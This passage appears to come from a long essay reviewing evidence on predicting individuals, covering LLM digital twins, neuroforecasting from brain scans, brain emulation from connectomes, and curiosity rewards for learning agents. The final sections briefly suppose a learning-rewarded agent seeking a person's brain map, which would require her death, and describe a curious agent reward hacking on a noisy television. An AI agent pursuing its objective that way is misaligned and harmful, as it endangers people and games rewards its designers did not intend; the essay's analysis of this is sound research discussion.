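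A ratio of 87% may sound close to a copy of the person, but this simulation still gets 46 of the 150 answers wrong. The ratio is also high for methods that know nothing about the individual, since always giving the most common answer scores 75%. A more informative scale, like the completeness score of Fudenberg and colleagues, starts from a simple baseline. The share of the gap between the demographic simulation and the participants' own consistency that the interview closes is

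(69.4 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4) = 47%

Interviews and surveys together close 65% of it.

The ratio can also exceed 100%. The café customer who orders coffee on 80% of days matches her own earlier order only 68% of the time, so a forecast of coffee every day would score 80/68, or 118%. The result can depend on how researchers calculate the average. For personality, the combined simulation's average correlation with participants was 0.86, and their own two-week correlation was 0.95. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.91, but the average of the individual ratios is 1.00, presumably because a few inconsistent people have very high ratios.

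Those personality correlations compare five trait scores within one person. Most people may rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model that gave everyone the same typical profile could still score well. A harder test measures how accurately the model predicts differences between people on a single trait, which is the accuracy a café needs if it wants to serve each customer differently. On that test, the interview simulation's correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the participants' own retest.

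### Digital twins

Marketing researchers call a simulation of one real individual a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that every digital twin is lossy by design, because no set of inputs fully captures a person. Such a twin is predictively sufficient at best, and is not designed to be mechanistically complete.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset for building twins. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning, economic preferences and purchases. Each person spent 2.42 hours answering, on average. Twins built from the dataset scored 72% on held-out questions, or 88% after dividing by the participants' own consistency. But this first test did not compare the twins with simulations given only demographic facts.

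Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and 1,784 took part in at least one. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, playing each participant's twin. The studies measured 164 outcomes.

The accuracy score in this test includes partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is one-sixth of the scale's range and the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation is calculated across people, so it measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

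| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy over demographics. They did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving because twins can rank people correctly and still get their answers wrong. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are each off by one point, and so are twins that both answer 3, but only the first pair shows who gave the higher answer.

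The twins' answers also varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Centaur and others, but the highest correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

The revised study by Park and colleagues repeats some of these checks on its own participants, with better results. Simulations based on demographics matched a generic simulation on 75% of questions and the actual person on only 61%. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the generic simulation on 64% and the actual person on 73%.

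The type of question probably explains a good part of the difference between the two studies. GSS questions resemble one another, so someone's view on one kind of public spending is a good clue to her view on another. In a test on 100 people, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o predict GSS answers from other survey answers, and it was right 64% of the time. When they removed every question from the same block as the one being predicted, accuracy fell to 60%. The 19 new studies asked mostly about things the original 500 questions had not covered, which is closer to what a user of digital twins would want to know.

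### Models that expect people to be too rational

Peng and colleagues' twins also tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, unlike the people they were imitating. They failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of one product makes that product more popular. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one. The researchers suspect the model had learned the famous result from its training data.

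Park and colleagues also had trouble simulating choices in economic games. In the trust game, a player decides how much money to send to a stranger, who receives a larger sum and can return some of it. Participants sent 68% of their money on average, but the simulation based on interviews and surveys sent 52%. Its average error over five games was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than the 0.27 for the demographic simulation or the 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Another model, which the researchers trained on other participants' choices, sent too much, at 90%.

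*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites a finding by Ryan Liu and colleagues (2025) that language models predict that people will act more rationally than they actually do, and tests whether post-training affects such predictions. Developers first train a model to continue text, which produces a base model, and then post-train it to give responses that people approve of.

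Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. They gave each model the rules and the history of the game, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next move. In each comparison, the model whose probabilities correlated better with the human decisions counted as the better predictor. They also tested games played only once and choices between two lotteries.

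| Decisions to predict | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Games with many rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |

Post-training therefore helped when there was no history between the players, and hurt once there was. People who have been cheated tend to retaliate, and the researchers argue that post-training makes models underestimate this. In the standard theory of such training, the probability of a response x changes according to

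new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is how much the raters approve of x, and β controls how far training may move the model. Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that an insulted bargainer will reject an offer and 40% that she will accept. If accepting has an approval score higher by β, its odds are multiplied by e, or about 2.72. The odds of acceptance go from 0.67 to 1.81, and the forecast changes from 40% acceptance to 64%.

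This explanation is plausible because raters score a chatbot's replies, not its forecasts of bargainers. But it is unproven, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every other mechanism. They also treat the comparisons as independent in their significance tests, although many of the models belong to the same families and all predict the same decisions. Still, the advantage of base models in long games held across ten wordings of the prompt, and when both models received identical text.

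The results don't necessarily conflict with those from the economic games that participants played only once, where a post-trained model did badly, because the two studies measured different things. For those games, Shapira and colleagues tested whether a model could predict how average behaviour differs from one game to another. Park and colleagues tested whether a model could predict what each person would do in the same game. A model may do well on the first test and still fail to predict which people are generous.

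All the main twin results above come from post-trained models. Giving the same people's records to a base model and to its post-trained version would show how much of the twins' excess rationality comes from post-training.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A simulation can be wrong for several reasons, each of which suggests a different experiment. Its traces may lack the relevant information, the model may use them badly, the person may be inconsistent, or the answer may depend on something in her brain that the traces don't reveal.

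| Possible cause | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Missing traces | Give the same model more, or different, records of the same people |
| A poor model | Give the same records to a different model |
| Inconsistent people | Ask the same people the same questions again |
| Missing neural information | Add brain measurements to the best model with the fullest records |

Some of the errors on the GSS came from using a weak model. GPT-6.1 Sol was right five percentage points more often than GPT-4o when given the same prompt and the same transcripts from 50 participants. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, improved from 69.0% to 75.2% after training on other participants' answers to the same questions. Traces also affected accuracy, since the same training with only demographic facts produced a score of 62.2%.

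For the 19 new studies, the evidence suggests that the 500 recorded answers limited accuracy more than the language model did. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict each outcome directly from those answers. Even when it was trained on 650 people who had answered the new question, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The digital twins, which were given nobody's answer to the new question, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. A better language model would therefore probably have predicted only slightly better from the same records. Some of the error may also come from people answering the new questions inconsistently, and asking them again would show how much.

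The interviews contained little information about how participants would play the economic games. No transcript stated how the person would play, and a model searching for clues found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Predicting that a participant will repeat her choice from two weeks earlier gives an average error of 0.21, lower than that of any simulation, including those based on her two-hour interview. That prediction is still far from perfect because people are inconsistent here too. Within each game, the correlation between participants' choices on the two occasions was only 0.44.

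A retest can also limit how much neural information could add. On the 52 GSS questions with two possible answers, participants agreed with their earlier selves 88.4% of the time. Suppose each person has a fixed probability of giving each answer, and answers independently on the two occasions. If the inconsistency is spread evenly over people and questions, the more likely answer has a probability p that satisfies

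p² + (1 − p)² = 0.884

so p = 0.938, and the best forecast would be right 93.8% of the time. If people instead answer some questions by tossing a mental coin and the rest with complete consistency, the best forecast is right only 88.4% of the time. Other patterns fall between these limits.

The trained Qwen model answered 86.1% of these questions correctly. Better traces and models could therefore add about 2 to 8 points. The remaining 6 to 12 points would depend on whatever differed between the two occasions, such as a mood or a passing thought. If participants remembered some of their earlier answers, their real consistency is lower than measured and this remainder is larger.

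Brain measurements might predict some of that remainder. If a scan improved predictions only when taken just before the answer, it would be detecting one of these passing states. Researchers would then have to check whether the scan still improved predictions when the model was also given the person's own report of how she felt that morning.

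## Brain recordings and brain emulations

Park and colleagues' best simulations may have got some survey answers wrong because those answers depended on a passing state of the brain, such as a mood that had lifted two weeks later. A scanner might detect such a state. For about twenty years, researchers have scanned people making choices, and the results give some idea of how much brain data improve a forecast. How much detail a working copy of a brain would need is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes mostly from rats, crustaceans and flies.

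### The case for ignoring the brain

Economists disagree about whether brain data is useful to them. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, wanted to open the "black box" of the brain, much as organisational economists do with firms, which simpler theories treat as single decision makers. Their main idea was that the brain consists of several interacting systems, and that deliberate ones sometimes interrupt automatic ones. For example, they attributed much of people's dislike of risk to quick fear responses in the amygdala, which other brain regions can moderate or override.

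Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two Princeton economists, replied in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), which had circulated as a working paper since 2005. An economic model forecasts what people will choose when prices, incomes or information change. When economists say that someone maximises her utility, they mean only that her choices fit a consistent ranking of the options, not that her brain computes a quantity called utility. Because the model contains no claim about the brain, only people's choices can contradict it, not discoveries about the brain.

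Suppose a model predicts that the café customer will buy coffee when coffee and tea are the same price, and tea when coffee costs a dollar more. Its predictions of her purchases would be just as accurate even if a brain scan found nothing that resembled a comparison of prices.

David Levine sides with Gul and Pesendorfer in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, remarking that economists have no interest in what happens in the amygdala. Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2006), accepts that a finding about one subject can't refute a theory about another, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

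Other critics doubt that economists follow the rule themselves. Burkhard Schipper argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because it includes content that no choice procedure could reveal. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, object that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily dismiss some facts about how people process information but not others.

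Gul and Pesendorfer are right that brain data can't refute a theory that makes no claims about brains, but brain data could still improve a forecast. An ideal forecaster never does worse for having a scan as well as a record of behaviour. Whether the scan actually helps depends on whether people's choices are informationally closed over whatever the scanner measures, meaning that the record of behaviour already contains everything in the scan that would help predict future choices. Only experiments can settle whether this is true.

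### Predicting one person's choices

Economists sometimes need to predict what people would choose without any data on their choices, for instance because the option has never been on sale. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Camerer and colleagues (2014) tested whether brain activity could be used instead. They scanned people who were looking at snack foods but not choosing between them, and built models that linked these responses to the choices people made at other times. The models then predicted choices among new foods and by new groups of people, accurately enough for Smith and colleagues to call the method feasible. Their experiment is a good argument for scanning when there is no record of choices. A café that already has 200 of a customer's orders would want to know how much a scan improves on predictions made from those orders.

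Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) came closer to testing this in *When Brain Beats Behavior*. They showed 30 people 36 real appeals for money to make documentary films, taken from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each person lay in an fMRI scanner, looked at a picture for two seconds and a description for six, and then had four seconds to press "yes" or "no" to funding the project. Everyone had $5 to spend, and the experimenters carried out one of each person's decisions, picked at random, so the choices involved real money. After the scan, participants rated how much they liked each project, how likely it was to succeed and how it had made them feel.

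The analysis concentrated on a few regions. One was the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that becomes active when people anticipate something good. Another was the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which seems to combine different considerations into an overall value. The researchers also waited to see which of the 36 projects would reach their funding targets on the website, and 18 did.

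| What the forecast used | Accuracy for the person's own choice | Accuracy for success on Kickstarter |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Ratings (for Kickstarter, choices too) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Both of these | 85.7% | 56.5% |
| Activity across the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% |

Ratings predicted a person's own choice far better than the scan did, and adding the scan to the ratings made no difference. The test set contained only about 150 choices, so the gap between 86.4% and 85.7% amounts to a single choice.

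The ratings had an unfair advantage, however, because participants gave them after choosing. A forecaster couldn't have had them in advance, and people may rate a project more highly because they have just agreed to pay for it. If the ratings partly reflect the choice itself, a scan can add very little to them. A fairer test would compare predictions from each person's earlier choices with predictions from those choices plus a scan taken just before the next choice.

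Even so, 57.8% accuracy is poor for a machine that measured the brain in the seconds before the choice, because it means only about four more correct predictions in fifty than flipping a coin would give.

### Forecasting what crowds will do

The title of the 2017 paper refers to the last column of the table. The 30 participants' choices and ratings barely predicted which films the public would fund, while their brain activity predicted it somewhat better than chance. When Genevsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 other people and 36 other projects, forecasts based on behaviour were right 55.8% of the time, and forecasts based on activity in the selected brain regions were right 61.1% of the time. In both studies, the nucleus accumbens was the only region whose activity was associated with a project's success on the website.

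Both results are based on only 36 projects. The 59.1% accuracy means about 21 correct predictions, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in five. The whole-brain result means 24 correct predictions, which coin tosses would match or beat about one time in thirty. The replication makes luck a less likely explanation for the accumbens finding, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

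The forecasters could also have used the type of picture in each appeal. In the first study, 83% of the 12 appeals that showed faces reached their target, compared with 17% of the 12 that showed places and 50% of the 12 that showed text. A rule that predicted success for faces and failure for places, and guessed at random for text, would on average be correct for 10 + 10 + 6 = 26 of the 36 projects, or 72%, which is better than the whole-brain forecast. This rule has the benefit of hindsight, and Genevsky and colleagues controlled for the type of picture in their regressions, so it doesn't explain away their result. But they showed only that brain activity forecast the outcomes better than the behaviour of the same 30 people did, and a forecaster without a scanner could use more information than that behaviour.

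It may seem odd that brain activity could forecast a crowd better than the choices it helps to produce. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, explain it by dividing the value of an option into two parts:

value of option o to person i = value that people share + value particular to person i

On their account, the nucleus accumbens responds early and mostly reflects the shared part. The medial prefrontal cortex then adds personal considerations, such as memories and plans, and the final choice reflects both. These personal considerations are very important for predicting an individual's choice but add noise to a forecast about the public, and thirty people are too few to average it out, particularly if they are all students of about the same age.

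They tested this account by showing the same projects to 2,956 people online and a set of videos from another experiment to 992. For crowdfunding, the laboratory participants' choices accounted for 10% of the variation in how popular the projects were online, and their brain activity accounted for 25%. Among the quarter of the online sample who most resembled the laboratory participants, choices accounted for 19%, brain activity for 21%, and the two together for 36%. Among the quarter who resembled them least, the figures were 8%, 23% and 27%. Responses in the accumbens were also more similar across people than responses in the prefrontal cortex.

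The theory fits the crowdfunding results well but the video results less well. For the videos, laboratory choices accounted for less than 1% of the variation even among the most similar viewers, so something other than unrepresentative participants must have made behaviour uninformative. The online samples didn't closely match real markets either, since their preferences correlated only 0.12 and 0.24 with outcomes on the original websites. The study also reused brain data from earlier experiments, so it is not an independent replication of them.

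*Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the largest analysis so far, pooled raw data from 16 fMRI studies in which 572 people saw 739 messages, such as health campaigns, advertisements and film trailers. Activity in regions associated with reward and with thinking about other people correlated with a message's effectiveness, both for the people scanned and for large audiences. For large audiences, this activity added information beyond what the scanned people reported about the messages. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025), activity related to emotion tracked the response of large audiences but not that of the people scanned, which is roughly what the theory of shared value would predict.

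Several of the researchers who pooled these studies, including Genevsky and Knutson, had also run them, so outside replication is still needed. Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* acknowledges that the team can't yet explain why some brain processes matter more in some contexts than in others. The signals do seem to vary. In the first of two experiments on stock prices, activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast the direction of prices, but the result that held up in the preregistered second experiment was a link between activity in the anterior insula and turning points in the price.

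The effects outside the laboratory are also modest. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* reports a correlation of 0.28 between activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, and a year of sales at a restaurant chain. This activity accounts for about 8% of the variation in sales between dishes. A model that combined it with price, weight, survey answers and behaviour accounted for 33%.

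Cheaper equipment may make such forecasts more practical. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast 497 people's interest in investment pitches from the brain activity of 28 viewers, recorded with scalp electrodes. It also describes a search through the recordings for moments when brain activity predicted which pitches would win a deal. Because such a search tests many moments, some may match by chance, so its results need testing on new pitches.

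Brain scans may therefore help a company predict how the public will react to a film. The evidence that they help model a particular person is much weaker, because no experiment described here found that a scan improved on a good record of what that person does or says.

The poor accuracy of predictions from Genevsky and colleagues' brain scans tells us very little about how much the complete neural microstate would help, because the scans left out nearly everything in it. The scanner divided the brain into cubes 2.9 millimetres wide and measured each of them every two seconds. In the cortex, a cube that size would hold something like a million neurons. The scanner also measured blood oxygen, which lags behind the activity of the neurons by several seconds.

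### How one extra spike spreads

Nobody can record a complete microstate today, but biologists have some idea of how much of it a copy would have to get right. A neuron signals to others by firing a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated what would happen if a single neuron fired one extra spike.

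They recorded from neurons in the cortex of anaesthetised rats and measured how much a tiny extra input raised the chance that a neuron would fire. The answer was about 2%. A neuron in this part of the cortex has roughly 1,500 targets, so one extra spike causes about

1,500 × 0.019 ≈ 28

further spikes. If each of those had the same effect, there would be nearly 800 extra spikes at the next step and 22,000 at the one after. The growth can't continue like this, because inhibition keeps the overall level of activity in check. But the exact pattern of spikes would soon be quite different from what it would have been.

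London and colleagues conclude that the precise timing of most spikes in the cortex is noise. To compute reliably, the cortex probably has to rely on how often groups of neurons fire.

An emulation that got a single spike wrong would therefore stop matching its original's spikes within a fraction of a second. The original brain's activity would diverge in the same way if someone could rewind it and add a spike. It would be unreasonable to require an emulation to reproduce a person's exact brain activity over a whole day. At best, it could produce the same kind of activity and similar behaviour in similar circumstances. Its builders would have to specify how similar is enough, as they would under a standard of predictive sufficiency.

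The activity of a single neuron can occasionally affect what an animal does, though. In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to lick when they felt an electrical stimulus in the cortex, and then stimulated just one neuron. The rats responded slightly more often than they did without a stimulus, although the effect required a burst of spikes rather than a single spike.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

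Small disturbances can change a brain's exact activity but often leave its function intact. The best-known demonstration comes from a group of neurons that control the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Three types of neuron in this group fire in a fixed order, about once a second, to produce the pyloric rhythm.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, built a computer model with one neuron of each type and tried more than 20 million combinations of neuron properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 of them, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range found in real animals. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms despite very different parameters, including synapses many times stronger in one version than in another.

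Any of 450,000 models could therefore reproduce the rhythm, so the rhythm alone is not enough to determine how a particular lobster produces it. Anderson's argument about mental images has the same structure, but here the rival mechanisms are explicit enough to be counted.

The parameters still matter, since 98% of the combinations failed. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues found in 2002 that averaging the parameters of several versions of a model neuron that all behave the same way can produce a model that behaves differently from all of them. An emulation built from average measurements of many brains could have this problem. A weak synapse may work in one brain because something else there compensates for it, and averaging breaks up that pairing.

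Circuits that look the same in ordinary conditions can also behave differently under stress. When biologists warm these neurons in a dish, the rhythm speeds up but keeps its order over a wide range of temperatures. At extreme temperatures it breaks down, in ways that vary from crab to crab. A model with the right rhythm but the wrong parameters would be sufficient for ordinary seawater and might be useless in a heatwave.

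At smaller scales, some of the detail seems to average out. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* notes that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the spike with equations in four variables. A neuron's membrane contains a huge number of channels that open and close at random, but the equations use only the fraction that are open. So an emulation may not have to represent individual channels, though the randomness can matter in very thin nerve fibres with few channels.

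### Models built from wiring diagrams

The most ambitious models so far start from a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain or a region and the synapses between them. It shows the number of synapses between two neurons, and often whether they excite or inhibit. It usually doesn't show the synapses' exact strength, how readily each neuron fires, or the effects of chemicals that spread through the tissue and change how whole circuits behave.

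In 1986, biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Forty years later there is still no generally accepted emulation of the worm, so a wiring diagram evidently isn't enough by itself. Fruit fly projects have had more encouraging results, partly because none of them tried to emulate the whole animal.

Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated a fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The only adjustable number was the overall strength of a synapse.

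When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts. They also used the model to predict which neurons in between were necessary. They checked many of these predictions by switching neurons on or off in living flies, and most were correct. This is surprising, given how crudely the model represents each neuron. However, it works for short reflexes from a sense organ to a muscle, and the simulated brain is silent until someone stimulates it, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. The model also leaves out hunger, which changes how a fly responds to sugar.

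Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, estimated the missing properties in a different way. They took the wiring of 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's brain that detects movement, and assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties. This left 734 unknown numbers, which they adjusted by training the network to detect movement in videos while keeping the wiring fixed. The trained models predicted how the types of neuron respond to light and movement, and the predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, none of which had been used in the training.

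To use this method, researchers need to know what the circuit is for. Detecting movement is a well-defined task that they can score. Nobody could write down the corresponding task for a whole human brain, and training a copy to do what a particular person does would require the behavioural traces that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied what the wiring leaves open in general. In the simplest case, suppose a single neuron excites itself through a synapse of strength 0.5, and its gain g says how strongly it responds to its input. Its activity r then changes at each step according to

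next r = g × 0.5 × r

If g is 1, the activity halves at every step and the trace of the input soon fades. If g is 2, the activity stays constant and the trace persists. If g is 3, the activity grows until something stops it. The wiring is identical in all three cases, so no one can tell them apart from the map alone. But anyone who measures the activity at two successive steps can work out g.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found much the same in large artificial networks. They built a "teacher" network and a "student" network, gave the student the teacher's wiring but not its neuron properties, and trained the student to imitate the teacher. Students that performed the teacher's task perfectly often still had quite different internal activity. When the student was also trained to match recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its remaining neurons came to match the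 teacher's too. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the number of neurons.

This is good news for emulation, because recording from a small fraction of neurons is far easier than recording from all of them. But the theory assumes that the student has the right equations and the exact strengths of the connections, and nobody has either for a real brain. Its conclusions also apply only to activity in the recorded conditions, so recordings made while someone drinks coffee may not be enough to predict how her brain would respond to a bereavement.

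The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* likewise lists recordings of activity as one of three things an emulation needs, along with a map of the wiring and a computer model that combines the two. It puts the cost of mapping at about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm and about $100 per neuron for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

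In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and presented it as a whole-brain emulation with a body. The company had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. A real fly controls its legs through a nerve cord, which this brain model doesn't include. The engineers therefore translated the activity of a few output neurons into commands such as "turn", and a separate controller moved the legs. Much of the lifelike behaviour in the video could come from that controller. Researchers could test this by scrambling the wiring of the simulated brain and seeing how much of the behaviour remains.

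Another way to model a brain is to train an artificial neural network on recordings of neurons. Researchers now do this with the type of network behind chatbots, and it may learn to predict the neurons' activity without any wiring diagram. The Transmitter warns that such a network might forecast firing rates accurately without revealing what the circuit computes, and compares it to models that predicted the paths of planets without learning Newton's mechanics. Neural activity, like drink orders, can be modelled without mechanistic completeness.

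### Why mapping a brain destroys it

The branches of a neuron can be less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, and the gap at a synapse is about a fifth of that width. Both are too small for an ordinary light microscope to resolve, because they are smaller than the wavelength of light. Electron microscopes can resolve them, but electrons pass through only extremely thin samples.

To map the brain's wiring, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals that lock its proteins in place, stain it with heavy metals, embed it in resin and cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick. They photograph each slice, and software traces the neurons from one image to the next. The fixing alone kills every cell. Some newer methods swell the tissue until a light microscope can make out the synapses, or use powerful X-rays, but they too use dead tissue.

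In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which a surgeon had removed to reach the source of a patient's seizures. The tissue contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is around 1.2 million times as large, so images of it at the same resolution would take up roughly 1.7 million petabytes.

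Nobody knows how to do a harmless scan at this level of detail, though nothing in physics obviously rules it out. The smallest units in an fMRI scan of a living brain each contain many thousands of neurons, and implanted electrodes record single neurons but only a tiny proportion of them. For now, an agent that wants a person's complete wiring would have to scan her brain after death, either by waiting for her to die or by killing her.

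If Beiran and Litwin-Kumar are right that a wiring diagram needs recordings to go with it, someone has to make those recordings while the brain is still alive. A person who leaves only her preserved brain leaves the wiring diagram but not the recordings.

### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of whom specialise in memory, on whether a dead but well-preserved brain still holds a person's memories. About 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of their synapses, rather than on finer molecular detail or ongoing electrical activity. The respondents did not agree on how detailed a map of this structure would have to be to capture those memories.

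The survey respondents also estimated the probability that a person's long-term memories could in principle be extracted from a brain preserved with its structure intact. The median estimate was about 40%, but individual estimates ranged from near zero to near certainty. Respondents gave similar estimates for whether such a brain could be the basis of a working emulation. Their median forecasts for the first emulation of a living creature were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

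Some neuroscientists think the chance is high and others think it is close to zero, so the median of 40% doesn't represent a shared view. The survey is better evidence of this disagreement than of the chance itself. The respondents were volunteers, and people who find brain preservation interesting or ridiculous may have been more willing to take part. Kendziorra also runs a company that sells cryopreservation, though the answers were less favorable to cryopreservation than one might expect given that interest.

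Someone can consistently believe that memories are stored in the connections and doubt that anyone could read them out. The gains in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's networks were also physical properties, but the wiring diagram didn't include them. A memory might likewise depend on properties that the preserved structure records only indirectly, or in a form that nobody can interpret without having observed the brain's activity.

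An experiment would provide better evidence than another survey. Researchers could train some mice to fear one sound and others to fear a different one, preserve their brains, and ask a second laboratory to determine from maps of the synapses alone which sound each mouse had learned to fear. Success would show only that one simple memory can be read from such a map, and copying a person would require far more. Until such an experiment succeeds, the claim that a map of the synapses holds a person's memories in readable form rests on theory and opinion.

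## Agents rewarded for learning

An agent rewarded for learning might seek a map of a customer's synapses, even though the map would be of little use to a café that only wants to serve her the right drink. Researchers have built curious agents since the early 1990s, mostly because curiosity helps a program explore an unfamiliar environment. They have defined learning in several ways, and the definition determines whether such an agent would study only a person's behaviour or also the details of her brain.

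### Four ways to reward learning

The simplest reward is *prediction error*. The agent forecasts its next observation and earns more the more surprised it is:

r = −log₂ p(next observation | current observation, action)

An observation to which the agent gave a probability of 1/2 earns one bit, and one to which it gave 1/1,024 earns ten.

A second reward is information gain about the whole environment. If θ stands for everything the agent doesn't know about its environment, an observation x earns

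r = H[θ] − H[θ | x]

which is the drop in the agent's total uncertainty.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who proposed some of the earliest curiosity rewards in 1991, also suggested rewarding *learning progress*, meaning improvement in the agent's forecasts. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a research agenda based on this idea, defines it roughly as

r = L(old model; later data) − L(new model; later data)

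where L is the model's total surprise at the data. An efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to store an observation, so a model that predicts better also compresses better, and Schmidhuber's idea also goes by the name of compression progress.

The narrowest reward is information gain about a stated prediction. If y* is the thing to be predicted, such as the customer's next order, then

r = H[y*] − H[y* | x]

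The table shows the average reward, in bits, that an ideal Bayesian agent would earn from the toy person. She has ten fixed bits, but only bit 1 affects her choices. The table also shows the reward from a television that displays one of 1,024 equally likely pictures each time the agent presses a button. The agent already knows that the pictures are random. For learning progress, the "later data" are the next observation of the same kind.

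| Observation | Prediction error | Gain about everything | Learning progress | Gain about her next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A television picture | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her first choice | 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A choice after a long record | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A scan of all ten bits, before any choice | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.53 |
| A repeat of the scan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning the nine idle bits raises every reward except the one for predicting her next choice. Like the others, that reward is still higher for a scan than for watching her choose once, because a scan reads bit 1 directly.

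### The noisy television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as their only reward. These agents outscored randomly acting ones in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers encoded the screen. In Super Mario Bros., one agent discovered 11 levels. Agents also learned to stay alive, although they received no explicit reward for surviving, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

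Randomness spoils this reward. Even an agent with a perfect model of a random process keeps being surprised by it, and its average reward equals the entropy of the process. Burda and colleagues tested this in a virtual maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. An agent that received only this reward never found it, while an agent that was also curious typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

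The television needn't be truly random to have this effect, because something can be just as unpredictable to an agent with a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the environment. People might therefore have the same effect. The agent keeps earning 0.47 bits from each of the toy person's choices for as long as she lives, and real people would be a lasting source of surprise to an agent that couldn't work out how they choose. It would have no incentive to understand them, because a better model would only lower its reward.

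*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats television-watching as reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The agent's prediction error stays high, but the value of the information is zero because no picture would help the agent act better.

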